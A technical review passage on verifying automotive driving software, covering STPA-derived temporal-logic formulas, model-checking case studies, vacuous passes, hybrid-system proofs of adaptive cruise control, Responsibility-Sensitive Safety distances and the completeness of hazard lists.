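
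The repaired faults were in a chart that the researchers drew from BMW's specification and the hazard analysis, rather than extracted from the code that runs in the car. The paper doesn't report which formulas failed or whether BMW's software had any of the same faults. The counterexamples helped the team correct the chart, which is useful if engineers then build software or tests from it.

The team generated 230 test cases from the repaired chart using a program that walked through it at random, choosing values for the inputs. Together the tests reached every state and about 83 per cent of the transitions. The paper also reports that they covered all the safety requirements. This is weaker than it sounds, because the program links a requirement to a transition by counting the words they share, and one linked test is enough for a requirement to count as covered.

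Only 20 of the 180 linked tests were run because BMW's time and hardware were limited. The safety analyst and a tester ran them on a German motorway in a BMW 7 Series, in cloudy weather. They avoided city streets for safety because the car was still under test. In one of the 18 successful tests, the car was travelling at 100 km/h with the cruise control set to 83 and no vehicle ahead. The driver was pressing the gas pedal, and the software kept accelerating the car, as the model predicted.

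One of the other two appears to be a test that the team could not complete. The car should move off by itself after a stop of less than three seconds, but the testers could not reliably measure the stop of the car ahead when it lasted only a second or two.

The other was more serious. The car was above its desired speed and the cruise control was slowing it behind another vehicle when the driver pressed the cruise-control button. The car then slowed too gently to avoid a collision. The paper gives no speeds or distances and doesn't describe how the drive ended.

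All 86 formulas held in the model, but the car braked too weakly. There are at least three possible reasons. First, the formulas cover only whether the software sends a deceleration signal, so a signal that is too weak satisfies them. Second, the team built the contexts from six of the 11 process-model variables, leaving out the button. Pressing it could change the controller's state, but no formula specifies what should happen when a driver presses it while braking. Third, the car's software may differ from the chart.

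The road tests exposed behaviour that the model check could not. But the cruise control's 18 successes in 20 hand-picked tests are weak evidence of how often it would fail in traffic. The researchers also note that they could not test it with a bicycle in the lane or a small obstacle such as a stone.

Abdulkhaleq (2017), in *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*, concludes from the BMW study and a later one at the supplier Continental that the method scales to real systems. The BMW study supports this for one function of a car, with the method applied by its inventors. It did not compare the method with any other, so it does not show whether BMW's usual process would have found the same problems.

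### Alice's lost stop commands

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a check of Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition in simulated city traffic. The properties checked came from the intended behaviour of one module, Gcdrive, rather than from an STPA.

Gcdrive received two streams of commands. The car's path-following program controlled the throttle, brake and gears. The race organisers could send an emergency-stop signal with three values: pause, run and disable. Gcdrive combined the two in a machine with five states, called disabled, paused, running, resuming and shifting. The researchers modelled Gcdrive, the path follower and the organisers in Spin, a model checker for programs that run side by side, and checked seven LTL properties:

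1. After a disable command, the car eventually stays disabled for ever, with full braking.
2. After a pause command, a car that is not disabled eventually becomes paused.
3. After a run command, a car that is not disabled eventually runs or resumes, unless the organisers send another command.
4. A resuming car eventually runs, unless the organisers pause or disable it.
5. The car does not become disabled before a disable command.
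6. The car brakes fully whenever it is disabled, paused, resuming or shifting, and a disabled car is in gear 0.
7. The car runs only if more than five seconds have passed since the run command.

The first four formulas use "eventually" without a deadline, so a car that drove on for a minute after a pause command would still satisfy the second.

An early version of Gcdrive failed the check. The counterexample showed that the machine's state did not change as it should when a stop command arrived. Gcdrive read the latest emergency-stop command only at the start of each cycle. If the organisers sent pause in the middle of a cycle and run immediately afterwards, Gcdrive read only run, and the car did not stop.

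The researchers added three assumptions to the model:

- Gcdrive's control program runs at least once for every emergency-stop command.
- It uses the command it read at the start of a cycle until the cycle ends.
- Every command eventually arrives.

With these assumptions, Spin verified the properties. The team then changed the car's software so that Gcdrive stored all emergency-stop commands in a queue and processed them one by one.

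This is a good use of a counterexample. The queue provides what the assumptions require of the rest of the software. To find the fault, a tester would have had to send two commands within a single cycle, which is easy to do on purpose but unlikely to happen by chance. The paper does not report how many states Spin explored.

### A lane change to the wrong side

In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) checked software that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing for automated driving. The program, written in MATLAB, manages a lane change from start to finish. A planner requests a change to the left or right, or no change, and the program sends commands to the software that plans the car's path. The requirement was that if the car changes lane, it must move to the side it has indicated.

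They translated the program by hand into a state machine with 76 locations, 144 transitions and 20 variables. The requirement became a second, very small machine. When a lane change finishes, this machine compares the indicated side with the side of the change, and if they differ it enters a dead end. A tool called Supremica then searched for a way to get stuck. In LTL the requirement would be

G(lane change finished → indicated side = side of change).

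Combining the two machines gave 1,522,117 reachable states. In less than a second, Supremica found that the dead end was reachable and returned a counterexample of 43 events. A tester is unlikely to guess such a long sequence.

A similar fault was already known. Zita had modelled the module earlier, in *Application of formal verification to the lane change module*, and found several bugs. According to Selvaraj and colleagues, one of them let the car indicate right, check the traffic on the right and then move left. Zita's unit tests reproduced the incorrect behaviour in the real code. Correcting the code removed some of the errors.

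This is stronger evidence than the BMW study provides, because the faults were in existing driving software and not only in a model drawn for the check. It also shows that a hand-made model can be accurate enough to find real bugs. Had Zenuity used STPA, the fault would have been an ordinary "provided" entry, in which the controller commands a lane change to the left while the car is indicating right.

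The requirement would still miss a car that starts to move the wrong way and then stops before finishing the lane change, because the small machine compares the two sides only when a lane change finishes. Selvaraj and colleagues also tried two other verification tools, and concluded that proving such software correct takes several methods and that the right level of detail for the model is hard to find.

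### When the model is too large to search

Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, checked an automated-driving system for BMW that was much larger than a cruise control. It has a main channel and a backup, and software called the arbitration logic decides which of them drives when something fails. The properties came from the functional specification and from safety goals under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic failures. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, list one such goal: after a failure, the logic must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds.

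The model had about 1,500 lines, 69 state variables and 38 LTL formulas. It allowed 42 failures, and the team wanted to check each failure alone and every ordered pair of failures, 1,806 cases in all. NuSMV's usual search ran out of memory or ran for hours on some of them. The team switched to bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples only up to a fixed length, here 70 steps. All 1,806 cases then took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.

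Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so 70 steps cover 0.7 seconds of driving, of which the system needs the first 0.15 to start up. The search therefore shows that no violation occurs in the first 0.7 seconds of the model. Fritzsch and colleagues chose the bound to cover the start-up, the failures and the switches that follow, after which they consider the system stable. This assumption is reasonable, but it rests on engineering judgment, and the search doesn't verify it. They also note that all the control units act at the same moment in the model but not in the car, so the search could miss a fault that depends on the order in which they act.

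Schmid and colleagues report that, despite these limits, the check found failures other analyses would have overlooked. The industry usually lists each component's failures and traces their effects instead, but this becomes impractical with so many states and failure paths.

A model checker can also run while a robot is moving, if the model is small. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes a robot that models only its immediate surroundings, as detected by its own sensors, and checks that model to choose a path that avoids an imminent collision. This is a planning method and does not replace checking the controller before the vehicle is on the road.

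### Formulas that hold because nothing happens

If the context v never occurs in the model, G(v → a) is vacuously true, meaning that it holds whatever the controller does, and the model checker reports a pass just as it would for a good controller.

Suppose an engineer checks the small cruise control and declares that the gap ranges from 5 to 100 metres, while the minimum distance is 2 metres. The gap in the model then never equals stopDist, so the formula G(dist = stopDist → stop) holds even if the engineer forgot to draw a stop state. In the car, the gap can fall to 1 metre, and the controller would have no stop state to enter.

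The Stuttgart translation can produce the same effect. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's published algorithm, a variable keeps its old value unless an action in the chart changes it. In the train-door example, the variable for a person in the doorway starts as false and would stay false, because nothing the door controller does can put a person there. The rule against closing the door on a person would then hold even for a controller that closes the door at random. The train-door file printed in the same article omits this part of the algorithm, so a person can appear at any step and the rule does test the controller.

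It is hard to tell which of the two happened in the robot study. The robot's model started with a distance of 150 centimetres and a desired speed of 45 centimetres per second, and it calculated the time gap as distance divided by speed. The article explains how speed and time gap change but not how distance does. If the distance never changed, the time gap would not fall below about 3.3 seconds, and the requirement to stop at a gap of zero would hold without the stopping being tested. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner attribute the clean result to having built the chart from the requirements. This is plausible, but a vacuous pass would give the same result.

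The BMW results raise a similar doubt. Two of the three printed formulas forbid accelerating while the controller is in its stop or decelerate state. Any chart that never sends an acceleration signal in those states satisfies them, whatever the time gap. The third forbids accelerating in the accelerate state when the time gap is too short. Because of the one-step delay in the translation, any chart that accelerates should violate this formula unless the model prevents the gap from shrinking at the wrong moment. The formula held in the end, so the model probably restricted the gap. If the restriction kept the gap from ever being too short in that state, the formula held vacuously.

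Some vacuous passes are harmless. For example, a pairwise table has to include every pair of speed and state, even a car that is in the stop state and moving faster than its desired speed. A formula about this pair can never fail because the pair never occurs in the model.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues print Alice's seventh property as G(running → timer > 5), but the timer in their model only counts from 0 to 5, so the printed formula holds only if the car never runs. This is most likely a misprint for "at least 5". The fourth property requires a resuming car to run eventually unless the organisers stop it again, so a model in which the car never ran would probably have failed it. Progress requirements like this one are useful because they fail on models in which too little happens.

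An engineer can also check for vacuous passes directly. For each context v, the model checker tests G ¬v, which means that the context never occurs. This formula should fail, with a counterexample that reaches the context. If it holds, the original formula passed vacuously. In the cruise control with the wrong range, G ¬(dist = stopDist) would hold and reveal the mistake. The 86 BMW formulas would need at most 86 further checks, which is little work if each takes as long as the robot's checks.

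The Kiel timing formulas need a slightly different test because their condition includes the command. A controller that never brakes satisfies the "stopped too soon" formula, so the engineer should check that G ¬(v ∧ a) fails. This shows that the controller brakes in the context at least once.

A run that reaches the context shows one way it can occur in the model, but the real car may get there in other ways. In the model, the gap may shrink to brakeDist only because the car ahead slows down gradually. If no car in the model cuts in from the next lane, the gap never jumps from accDist to stopDist in one step, and the check doesn't cover what the controller does after such a jump.

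## Whether correct commands make the motion safe

The formulas from the hazard analysis constrain a controller's commands, but whether two cars collide depends on how the cars move. To predict the motion from the commands, engineers must make assumptions about the sensors, the brakes, the road and other drivers. Several groups have built such assumptions into their models, so their proofs also cover distances and speeds.

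### From wheel pulses to locked doors

Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, write out every assumption for one small system, a car's automatic door locks. The doors should be locked while the car is moving, so that nobody falls out, and unlocked while it is stopped, so that people can escape from a fire. The software receives pulses from wheel sensors, because it cannot observe the movement directly, and sends a lock signal to the doors.

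Their argument joins four statements:

| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| The car is moving if and only if its wheels are turning | Assumption about the road |
| The wheels are turning if and only if the sensors send pulses | Assumption about the sensors |
| The sensors send pulses if and only if the software sends the lock signal | Constraint on the software, from STPA |
| The software sends the lock signal if and only if the doors are locked | Assumption about the locks |

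Together these imply that the car is moving if and only if its doors are locked, which is the requirement. Checking the software can establish only the statement about pulses and lock signals.

If the driver brakes hard on ice and the wheels lock, the sensors send no pulses even though the car is still moving. The software then withholds the lock signal, as its constraint requires, and the doors are unlocked while the car skids. Innes and colleagues reproduced the skid in the driving simulator CARLA by lowering the road's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.5 or less while the car was moving. They had to work out by hand which simulator parameters corresponded to the broken assumption.

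The example resembles the 1993 accident of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw. Its wheels aquaplaned on a wet runway, and software that relied partly on wheel speed to detect a landing delayed the devices that slow the aircraft.

The door-lock proof also ignores delays, because its logic does not represent elapsed time. In a real car, the doors stay unlocked from the moment the car moves off until the first pulse arrives and the lock responds. That hardly matters for a door, but a similar delay in a cruise control can determine whether the car stops in time.

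### Two cars at 30 metres per second

Suppose the engineers of the small cruise control fix safeDist at 60 metres and the minimum distance at 2 metres. Two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with exactly 60 metres between them. The car ahead makes an emergency stop, braking at 8 m/s². The following car's software responds with decelerate, but neither decelerate nor stop can make the car brake harder than 4 m/s².

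A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The lead car therefore stops after 900/16 = 56.25 metres, and the follower can travel 60 + 56.25 = 116.25 metres before it reaches the lead car's bumper.

| | No delay | Delay of half a second |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking starts | 0 m | 15 m |
| Braking distance, 900/8 | 112.5 m | 112.5 m |
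| Total distance needed | 112.5 m | 127.5 m |
| Distance available | 116.25 m | 116.25 m |
| Result | Stops 3.75 m short | Hits the lead car |

With the delay, the follower would have needed an initial gap of 71.25 metres. It has 101.25 metres left for braking, so it hits at √(900 − 2 × 4 × 101.25) = √90, or about 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h).

The formula G(dist = brakeDist → decelerate) is true in both cases. If the delay is in the brakes, the controller sends decelerate at the first step where dist is brakeDist, but the car responds late. If the delay is in the sensor, dist stays at safeDist for half a second after the real gap has started to shrink, so the formula does not yet require deceleration.

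The spare 3.75 metres allow for a delay of only an eighth of a second, so a deadline in metric temporal logic helps only if it is at least that strict. With the earlier example of 0.3 seconds, the controller could meet its deadline and the car would still hit the one ahead at about 6.5 metres per second.

Making the safe distance depend on speed can make things worse. Many drivers learn to keep two seconds behind, which is also 60 metres at this speed. But once the follower slows a little, the two-second distance becomes shorter than the gap, and a controller that brakes only when the gap is too short releases the brake. On average it brakes gently, just enough to stay two seconds behind, until after about 1.4 seconds even its full 4 m/s² cannot keep the gap from falling below two seconds. By then it is too late, and the follower hits the lead car at about 11 metres per second even with no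 delay, although the controller decelerated whenever the gap was too short.

### Proofs that include the motion

A hybrid model combines a controller's discrete decisions with continuous movement. The controller sets an acceleration, the car then moves for a while according to differential equations, and the controller decides again. In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used such a model to prove that cars following a particular control rule never collide. They began with two cars in one lane. Four constants describe the cars:

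- A is the strongest acceleration.
- b is the braking that every car can achieve.
- B is the hardest braking of any car, so it is at least b.
- r is the longest time between two decisions.

In each round of the model, the lead car first chooses any acceleration from −B to A. The follower may always brake at b or harder, and if it has stopped it may stay stopped. It may do anything else, including keeping its speed, only if the gap passes a test. Then both cars move for at most r seconds, and the next round begins.

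The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. Writing v for the follower's speed and w for the lead car's, the invariant is

v²/(2b) < gap + w²/(2B).

The invariant is that if both cars braked now, the lead car at its maximum rate B and the follower only at b, the follower would stop behind the lead car. As long as the follower brakes at b or harder, its stopping place does not move forward. The lead car cannot brake harder than B, so its stopping place does not move backward. Braking at b or harder therefore preserves the invariant.

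If the follower accelerates, its stopping place does move forward, by at most (A/b + 1)(Ar²/2 + rv) metres in r seconds. The factor 1 accounts for the distance covered during that time and A/b for the longer braking distance afterwards. The test adds this amount in advance:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ar²/2 + rv) < gap + w²/(2B).

B must be at least b because stopping places alone don't rule out a collision on the way. A car with excellent brakes, travelling at 40 metres per second one metre behind a car with poor brakes travelling at 30, could have a stopping place well behind the other car's and still hit it before either stopped. This cannot happen when B is at least b, because the invariant would make the follower the slower car wherever the two touched, and a slower car cannot catch the one in front.

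In the worked case the invariant holds, with 112.5 metres on the left and 116.25 metres on the right. But with a reaction time of half a second and an acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the left side of the test comes to about 135.4 metres, which is more than the right side. A controller that followed the rule would therefore already have been braking at a gap of 60 metres, before the lead car did anything.

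Loos and colleagues carried out the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. It covers all values of the four constants at once, whereas the Stuttgart model checker needs whole numbers in a fixed range. They then extended the proof to any number of cars in a lane, to lanes that cars enter and leave, and finally to a highway with any number of lanes. The extensions deal with dangers that two cars cannot create. For example, if two cars merge at the same time, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it, the third car may have to slow down for one and speed up for the other, which is impossible. In the proved system, a car may enter a lane only where it satisfies the invariant with respect to the car ahead and the car behind satisfies it with respect to the entering car.

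The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each car receives accurate data within r seconds and can identify the car directly ahead.
- A new acceleration takes effect at once.
- The lane is straight, and cars have no length (this last point is easy to correct).
- Every car keeps to the rule, including cars that change lanes.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet in mixed traffic, because a human driver can cut in anywhere. Sensor errors and curved lanes were left for future work. Real brakes also take time to build up pressure, and an engineer would have to cover this delay by choosing a larger r.

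The choice of r also involves a trade-off. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, a later paper by Loos, Witmer and colleagues, examines cars that receive updates by radio. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive before the timeout expires, but it lowers the maximum safe acceleration.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. Its best-known formula gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. In the notation above it is

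d = vr + Ar²/2 + (v + Ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The follower is assumed to accelerate at A for the whole reaction time and then brake at b, while the lead car brakes at B from the start. Multiplying out the square turns the formula into the test used by Loos and colleagues, solved for the gap. A car that finds itself closer than d must respond within the reaction time and brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again.

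The next table applies the formula to two cars at 30 metres per second, with different assumptions about the cars.

| Reaction time r | Acceleration A | Own braking b | Lead car's braking B | Required gap d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 71.25 m |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79.1 m |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 102.75 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 108.75 m |
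| 0.5 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15 m |

The row with a gap of 71.25 metres is the worked case, so the follower at 60 metres was too close before either car braked. The other rows show how much the required gap depends on the constants. If a manufacturer assumes its car always brakes at 8 m/s², the formula allows it to follow at 15 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if the road is wet and the follower manages only 4 m/s² while the lead car has better tyres.

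The formula also repairs the rule "decelerate whenever too close". Petzold and von Hanxleden's generated cruise control takes safeDist as an input from other code. If that code calculates d from both cars' speeds, the generated controller does what the two-car proof requires, provided that:

- the car starts at least d behind
- decelerate and stop both brake at b or harder
- accelerate never exceeds A
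- a whole cycle, from measurement to braking, takes no longer than r

The hazard analysis covers none of this, and the process model would need the lead car's speed, which the small example does not include.

Proofs in the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework now have a dedicated logic, differential Floyd–Hoare logic, which descends from the logic used in the cruise-control proofs. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* lists it among recent methods for checking driving software in this way.

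### Building a controller from requirements on speed and distance

Temporal logic can also describe the motion itself. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, started from the international standard for adaptive cruise control and wrote its requirements as LTL formulas about the car's speed, the gap and the force on the wheels. The gap, measured in time, must never fall below one second when the car is in time-gap mode:

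G(time-gap mode → gap ≥ 1 second).

For comfort, the wheel force must always stay between −0.3 and 0.2 times the car's weight. A progress formula requires that if the car remains in time-gap mode permanently, the gap eventually stays at or above 1.4 seconds.

These formulas look like the ones from the hazard analysis, but they specify a result and not the commands that achieve it. A synthesis program has to find those commands, given a model of how the car moves. The model includes air and rolling resistance and allows the lead car any acceleration within limits.

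For the safety part, the program uses the same kind of search as in the game described earlier, but a position is now a combination of the car's speed, the gap and the lead car's speed. The program deletes a position if no permitted wheel force guarantees that the car will be in one of the remaining positions half a second later, whatever the lead car does.

Nilsson and colleagues synthesized a controller in two ways. The first method computed directly with regions of continuous values and took 1 minute and 50 seconds. It used a simplified equation for air resistance, which they proved was safe to substitute. The second method replaced the continuous values with a grid. Building the grid model took 70 hours and the synthesis another 18, but this method always terminates and can handle the original equations.

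The result is a controller and an explicit set of starting conditions in which its guarantee holds, so the car can hand over to the emergency brake or the driver as soon as it leaves the set. The size of the set depends on the assumptions about the lead car. In the standard setting, the lead car drives at no more than 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 0.97 m/s². Raising these limits to 35 m/s and 3 m/s² shrinks the set. The lead car in the worked case brakes at 8 m/s², so neither setting covers it.

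The formulas hold at the sampling instants, which are half a second apart in the synthesis, so the gap between the cars may fall slightly short of the required distance in between. The model also ignores measurement delays and sensor noise. Nilsson and colleagues point to known ways of correcting for both problems by adding a margin. Their simplified car model behaved much like a far more detailed one in the simulator CarSim. This result supports the equations of motion but does not test the assumptions about other drivers.

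A car that follows a lane has to steer while controlling its speed. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) addresses this combination, again by keeping the car inside a set of states that it never has to leave.

### Faulty controllers with valid proofs

A proof about motion covers every run of the model, but the model may leave out runs that matter. Zhao and colleagues rank formal methods above simulation and road tests on coverage of driving situations, but below both on the realism of the model. Even a simple model can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) show this in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* with two faulty controllers that they proved safe in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

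In both cases, a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. An ordinary driving program requests an acceleration, and a safety controller can replace the request with full braking. The model sets the obstacle's position at the start of each round of length T. It assumes that the obstacle is never too close for the car to stop in front of it, since otherwise no controller could be safe.

The first controller checks only whether the car could reach the obstacle within the coming round at full acceleration, and ignores the distance needed to stop afterwards. For example, suppose a car is at rest one metre from an obstacle, rounds last one second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s². At full acceleration the car would cover exactly one metre, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². One second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s.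 It needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 metres away.

On a road the car would hit the obstacle. In the model, the next round begins by picking the obstacle's position again, and the assumption now excludes every position closer than 0.54 metres. The model therefore drops the run in which the obstacle stays put and continues only with runs in which it has moved out of the way. The proof that the car never passes the obstacle succeeds because the controller's own actions have restricted where the obstacle can be.

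The second case adds the assumption that, in every round, the driving program requests an acceleration that keeps the car within its present braking distance. Since the obstacle is always at least a braking distance away, the car cannot pass it whatever the safety controller does. The proof therefore succeeds even with the same inadequate check as before. Taken literally, the printed assumption also means that a car starting from rest never moves, because its braking distance is zero.

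Selvaraj and colleagues propose a condition against each error, and a prover can check both:

- From every state that satisfies the loop invariant, the obstacle must be able to stay where it is. The invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" fails this condition, because it includes states in which the car is too close to stop. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in front of the obstacle, meets it. The faulty controller does not preserve the stronger invariant, so the false proof is no longer possible.
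- Without the safety controller, some run of the model must violate the invariant. If none does, the proof says nothing about the controller.

The condition about removing the controller resembles the check for vacuous passes in model checking. It is stricter in one respect, because finding a run of the model that ends safely would not have exposed the second error.

The corrected controller approves a request only if the car could accelerate for a full round and still stop before the obstacle. In the example, this requires 1 + 2²/6, or about 1.67 metres, so the controller does not let the car move off towards an obstacle one metre away. This distance is the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance for a stationary lead car. Selvaraj and colleagues proved the corrected model safe and showed that it meets both conditions.

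Monitoring the assumptions while the car drives would not have caught the first error in time. The monitor would raise an alarm when the obstacle was closer than the braking distance, but by then the controller would already have accelerated. Controllers synthesized from temporal logic have the same problem. A specification of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the car is safe" is true whenever the assumption is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption fail. Selvaraj and colleagues cite a review of this problem that found no complete solution.

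The two-car proof by Loos and colleagues avoids this problem because the lead car's choices do not depend on what the follower does. The synthesized cruise control is less clear-cut, because its guarantee assumes that a car cuts in only at a gap and speed inside the controller's own set. A smaller set therefore means a stronger assumption about other drivers. Nilsson and colleagues try to make the set as large as they can, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

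### Plans on a grid and cars on a road

Recent work on planning tends to use discrete models and add the motion later. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* divides a highway into cells and extends temporal logic with operators for the cells in front, behind, to the left and to the right, and with names for the positions of individual cars. In one formula, which describes safe following, the lead car moves forward one cell or stays where it is at each step, and the follower also moves forward unless the lead car is in the way. A program searches for traces that satisfy a formula.

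Planning on a grid suits questions such as which lane to be in and whom to overtake. It cannot settle the worked case, because a car on the grid can stop instantly between steps, while a real one at 30 metres per second needs more than 50 metres even with hard braking. Connecting the grid plans to a controller is future work. The search is also too slow to run in a moving car, because the tests allowed up to ten minutes per formula and a typical control loop needs an answer ten times a second.

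*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) connects a plan to the vehicle's motion. The model checker NuSMV checks the claim that a vehicle on a grid has no collision-free path to its goal. If the claim is false, the counterexample is such a path. An optimization program then calculates accelerations that keep the vehicle on the path, within its physical limits and above a minimum safety margin expressed in signal temporal logic.

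The method assumes a known map and was tested in simulation. The optimizer also relies on a simplified equation of motion. As printed, this equation sets the vehicle's next position equal to its current velocity, because it uses continuous-time matrices in a discrete-time model. The program presumably uses the correct version, but the same error there would undermine the safety margin without making any temporal-logic formula false.

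Even correct models of the individual parts can miss what happens when the parts work together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with three sensible components. A planner chose the path, a safety system braked hard if the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller turned the wheels more slowly at low speed to protect the steering gear. When the car had to make a tight turn into traffic, opposite a concrete barrier, it could not steer fast enough and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system correctly braked, but the lower speed restricted the steering further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction. An analysis traced the behaviour to unsuitable parameters the engineers had chosen for the shape of the planned paths, and found no fault in the software's design.

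## How complete the list of unsafe control actions is

Neither model checking nor the Kiel rules will reveal a danger that the analysts overlook. How much is overlooked depends on the people doing the analysis, so evidence about it has to come from experiments and case studies.

### STPA against older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two common safety analysis methods. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts start with the parts and work out how each could fail and what would follow.

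The participants were 21 students in Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. They formed three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door, an anti-lock brake or a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. For each method, a group had two hours of training and two hours for the analysis. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements in the group's report.

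| Mean over the three systems | Fault trees | Failure modes | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two methods, but it still had the highest share per hour of work (23 per cent, against 21 for failure modes and 16 for fault trees).

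Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which is misleading. They divided each method's number of requirements by the total from all three methods, because nobody knows how many a perfect analysis would contain. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which is possible only if no two groups reported the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the measure compares the lengths of the lists, and STPA's 44 per cent doesn't show what share of the dangers it found.

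The second measure may favour STPA, because some of the categories come from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. Each figure also averages only three analyses by beginners.

Two other comparisons also favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a study in which Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with STPA and with the aerospace industry's recommended process. STPA found hazards that the other process omitted, particularly those involving software and human operators, but Leveson invented STPA, so the comparison was not independent. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, measured four methods against a benchmark analysis of a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate, but a single analyst applied each method, so the result may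 reflect the analyst's skill.

### Whether two teams write the same list

In the Stuttgart experiment, only one group applied STPA to each system, so the results can't show whether a second group would have listed the same dangers.

Two independent lists would also give an estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 20 unsafe control actions, another lists 25, and 10 entries appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's entries. If it found half of all unsafe control actions, there are about 50 in total, and about 15 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because two teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

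*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* measured agreement between analyses done with CAST, a method for investigating accidents that uses the same accident model as STPA. Thirty expert analysts applied CAST and two other methods, AcciMap and AcciNet, in 180 hours of analysis. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, although different analysts agreed most closely when they used CAST. Agreement is probably harder to reach with STPA, because CAST analysts start from an accident that has already happened.

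### The Continental study

Abdulkhaleq's thesis applies STPA to a fully automated car that the supplier Continental was developing, a much larger system than a cruise control. The driving software plans a trajectory, a series of points that each have a time, position, speed and acceleration. It sends the trajectory to a motion controller, which operates the steering, engine and brakes.

| Item | Count |
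|---|---|
| Accidents | 26 |
| Hazards, in nine groups | 176 |
| Unsafe control actions | 29 |
| Process-model variables | 9 |
| Refined unsafe control actions, each with one formula | 129 |

The BMW study had only nine hazards. Some of the difference comes from Continental's looser use of the word "hazard". One of its hazards is that the vehicle doesn't receive the map location data, which would be a cause under the *STPA Handbook*'s definitions.

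The thesis presents the 129 formulas for later verification and reports no model check of them. Continental's developers used the analysis to assess the car's architecture. The study shows that the method can produce formulas for a system of this size, but it gives no evidence about whether the car's software satisfies them.

The nine variables include the type of road, the weather, the car's speed and the kind of object detected. Their values allow 1,296,000 combinations, which the software reduced to a small set, much as it did for BMW. A worse problem is that the variables cannot describe some situations. The variable for the detected object takes one value at a time, such as pedestrian, animal or motorcycle, so no context contains both a pedestrian ahead and a motorcycle alongside. No variable gives the distance to the object, so a formula that forbids accelerating when there is an obstacle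 applies equally at 5 metres and at 200 metres.

The list's completeness depends on the analysts' judgements as much as on the variables. In one cell of the table, the driving function sends an incorrect velocity while the vehicle is moving too fast. The analysts marked this as not hazardous, though another team might well disagree. Cells marked this way produce no formula, so if the mark is wrong, no later check of the software would reveal it.

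An entry in the list can also be correct while its formula is wrong. One requirement forbids accelerating on a two-way road in snow when the car has detected an obstacle and several other conditions hold. The printed formula has the value "none" where the English has "obstacle", so it forbids accelerating when nothing is in the way and omits the dangerous case, in which there is an obstacle. The formula for accelerating too early in the same situation contains the same error.

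### Loss scenarios that the formulas omit

Even a complete list of unsafe control actions would leave many loss scenarios without a formula. Thomas sorts these scenarios into four classes by where in the control loop the problem lies. The table applies the four classes to the cruise control's failure to decelerate at brakeDist. The last column shows whether G(dist = brakeDist → decelerate) is true.

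| Class | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | dist is brakeDist, and the software sends nothing | False |
| Unsafe feedback | The real gap is brakeDist, but a dirty sensor keeps dist at accDist | True |
| Unsafe control path | The software sends decelerate, but the message never reaches the brakes | True |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive the command, but the car slides on ice | True |

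The formula detects only the first class. Thomas's examples of causes in the control path include a conflicting command from another controller, an old buffered command that arrives out of order, and deliberate tampering.

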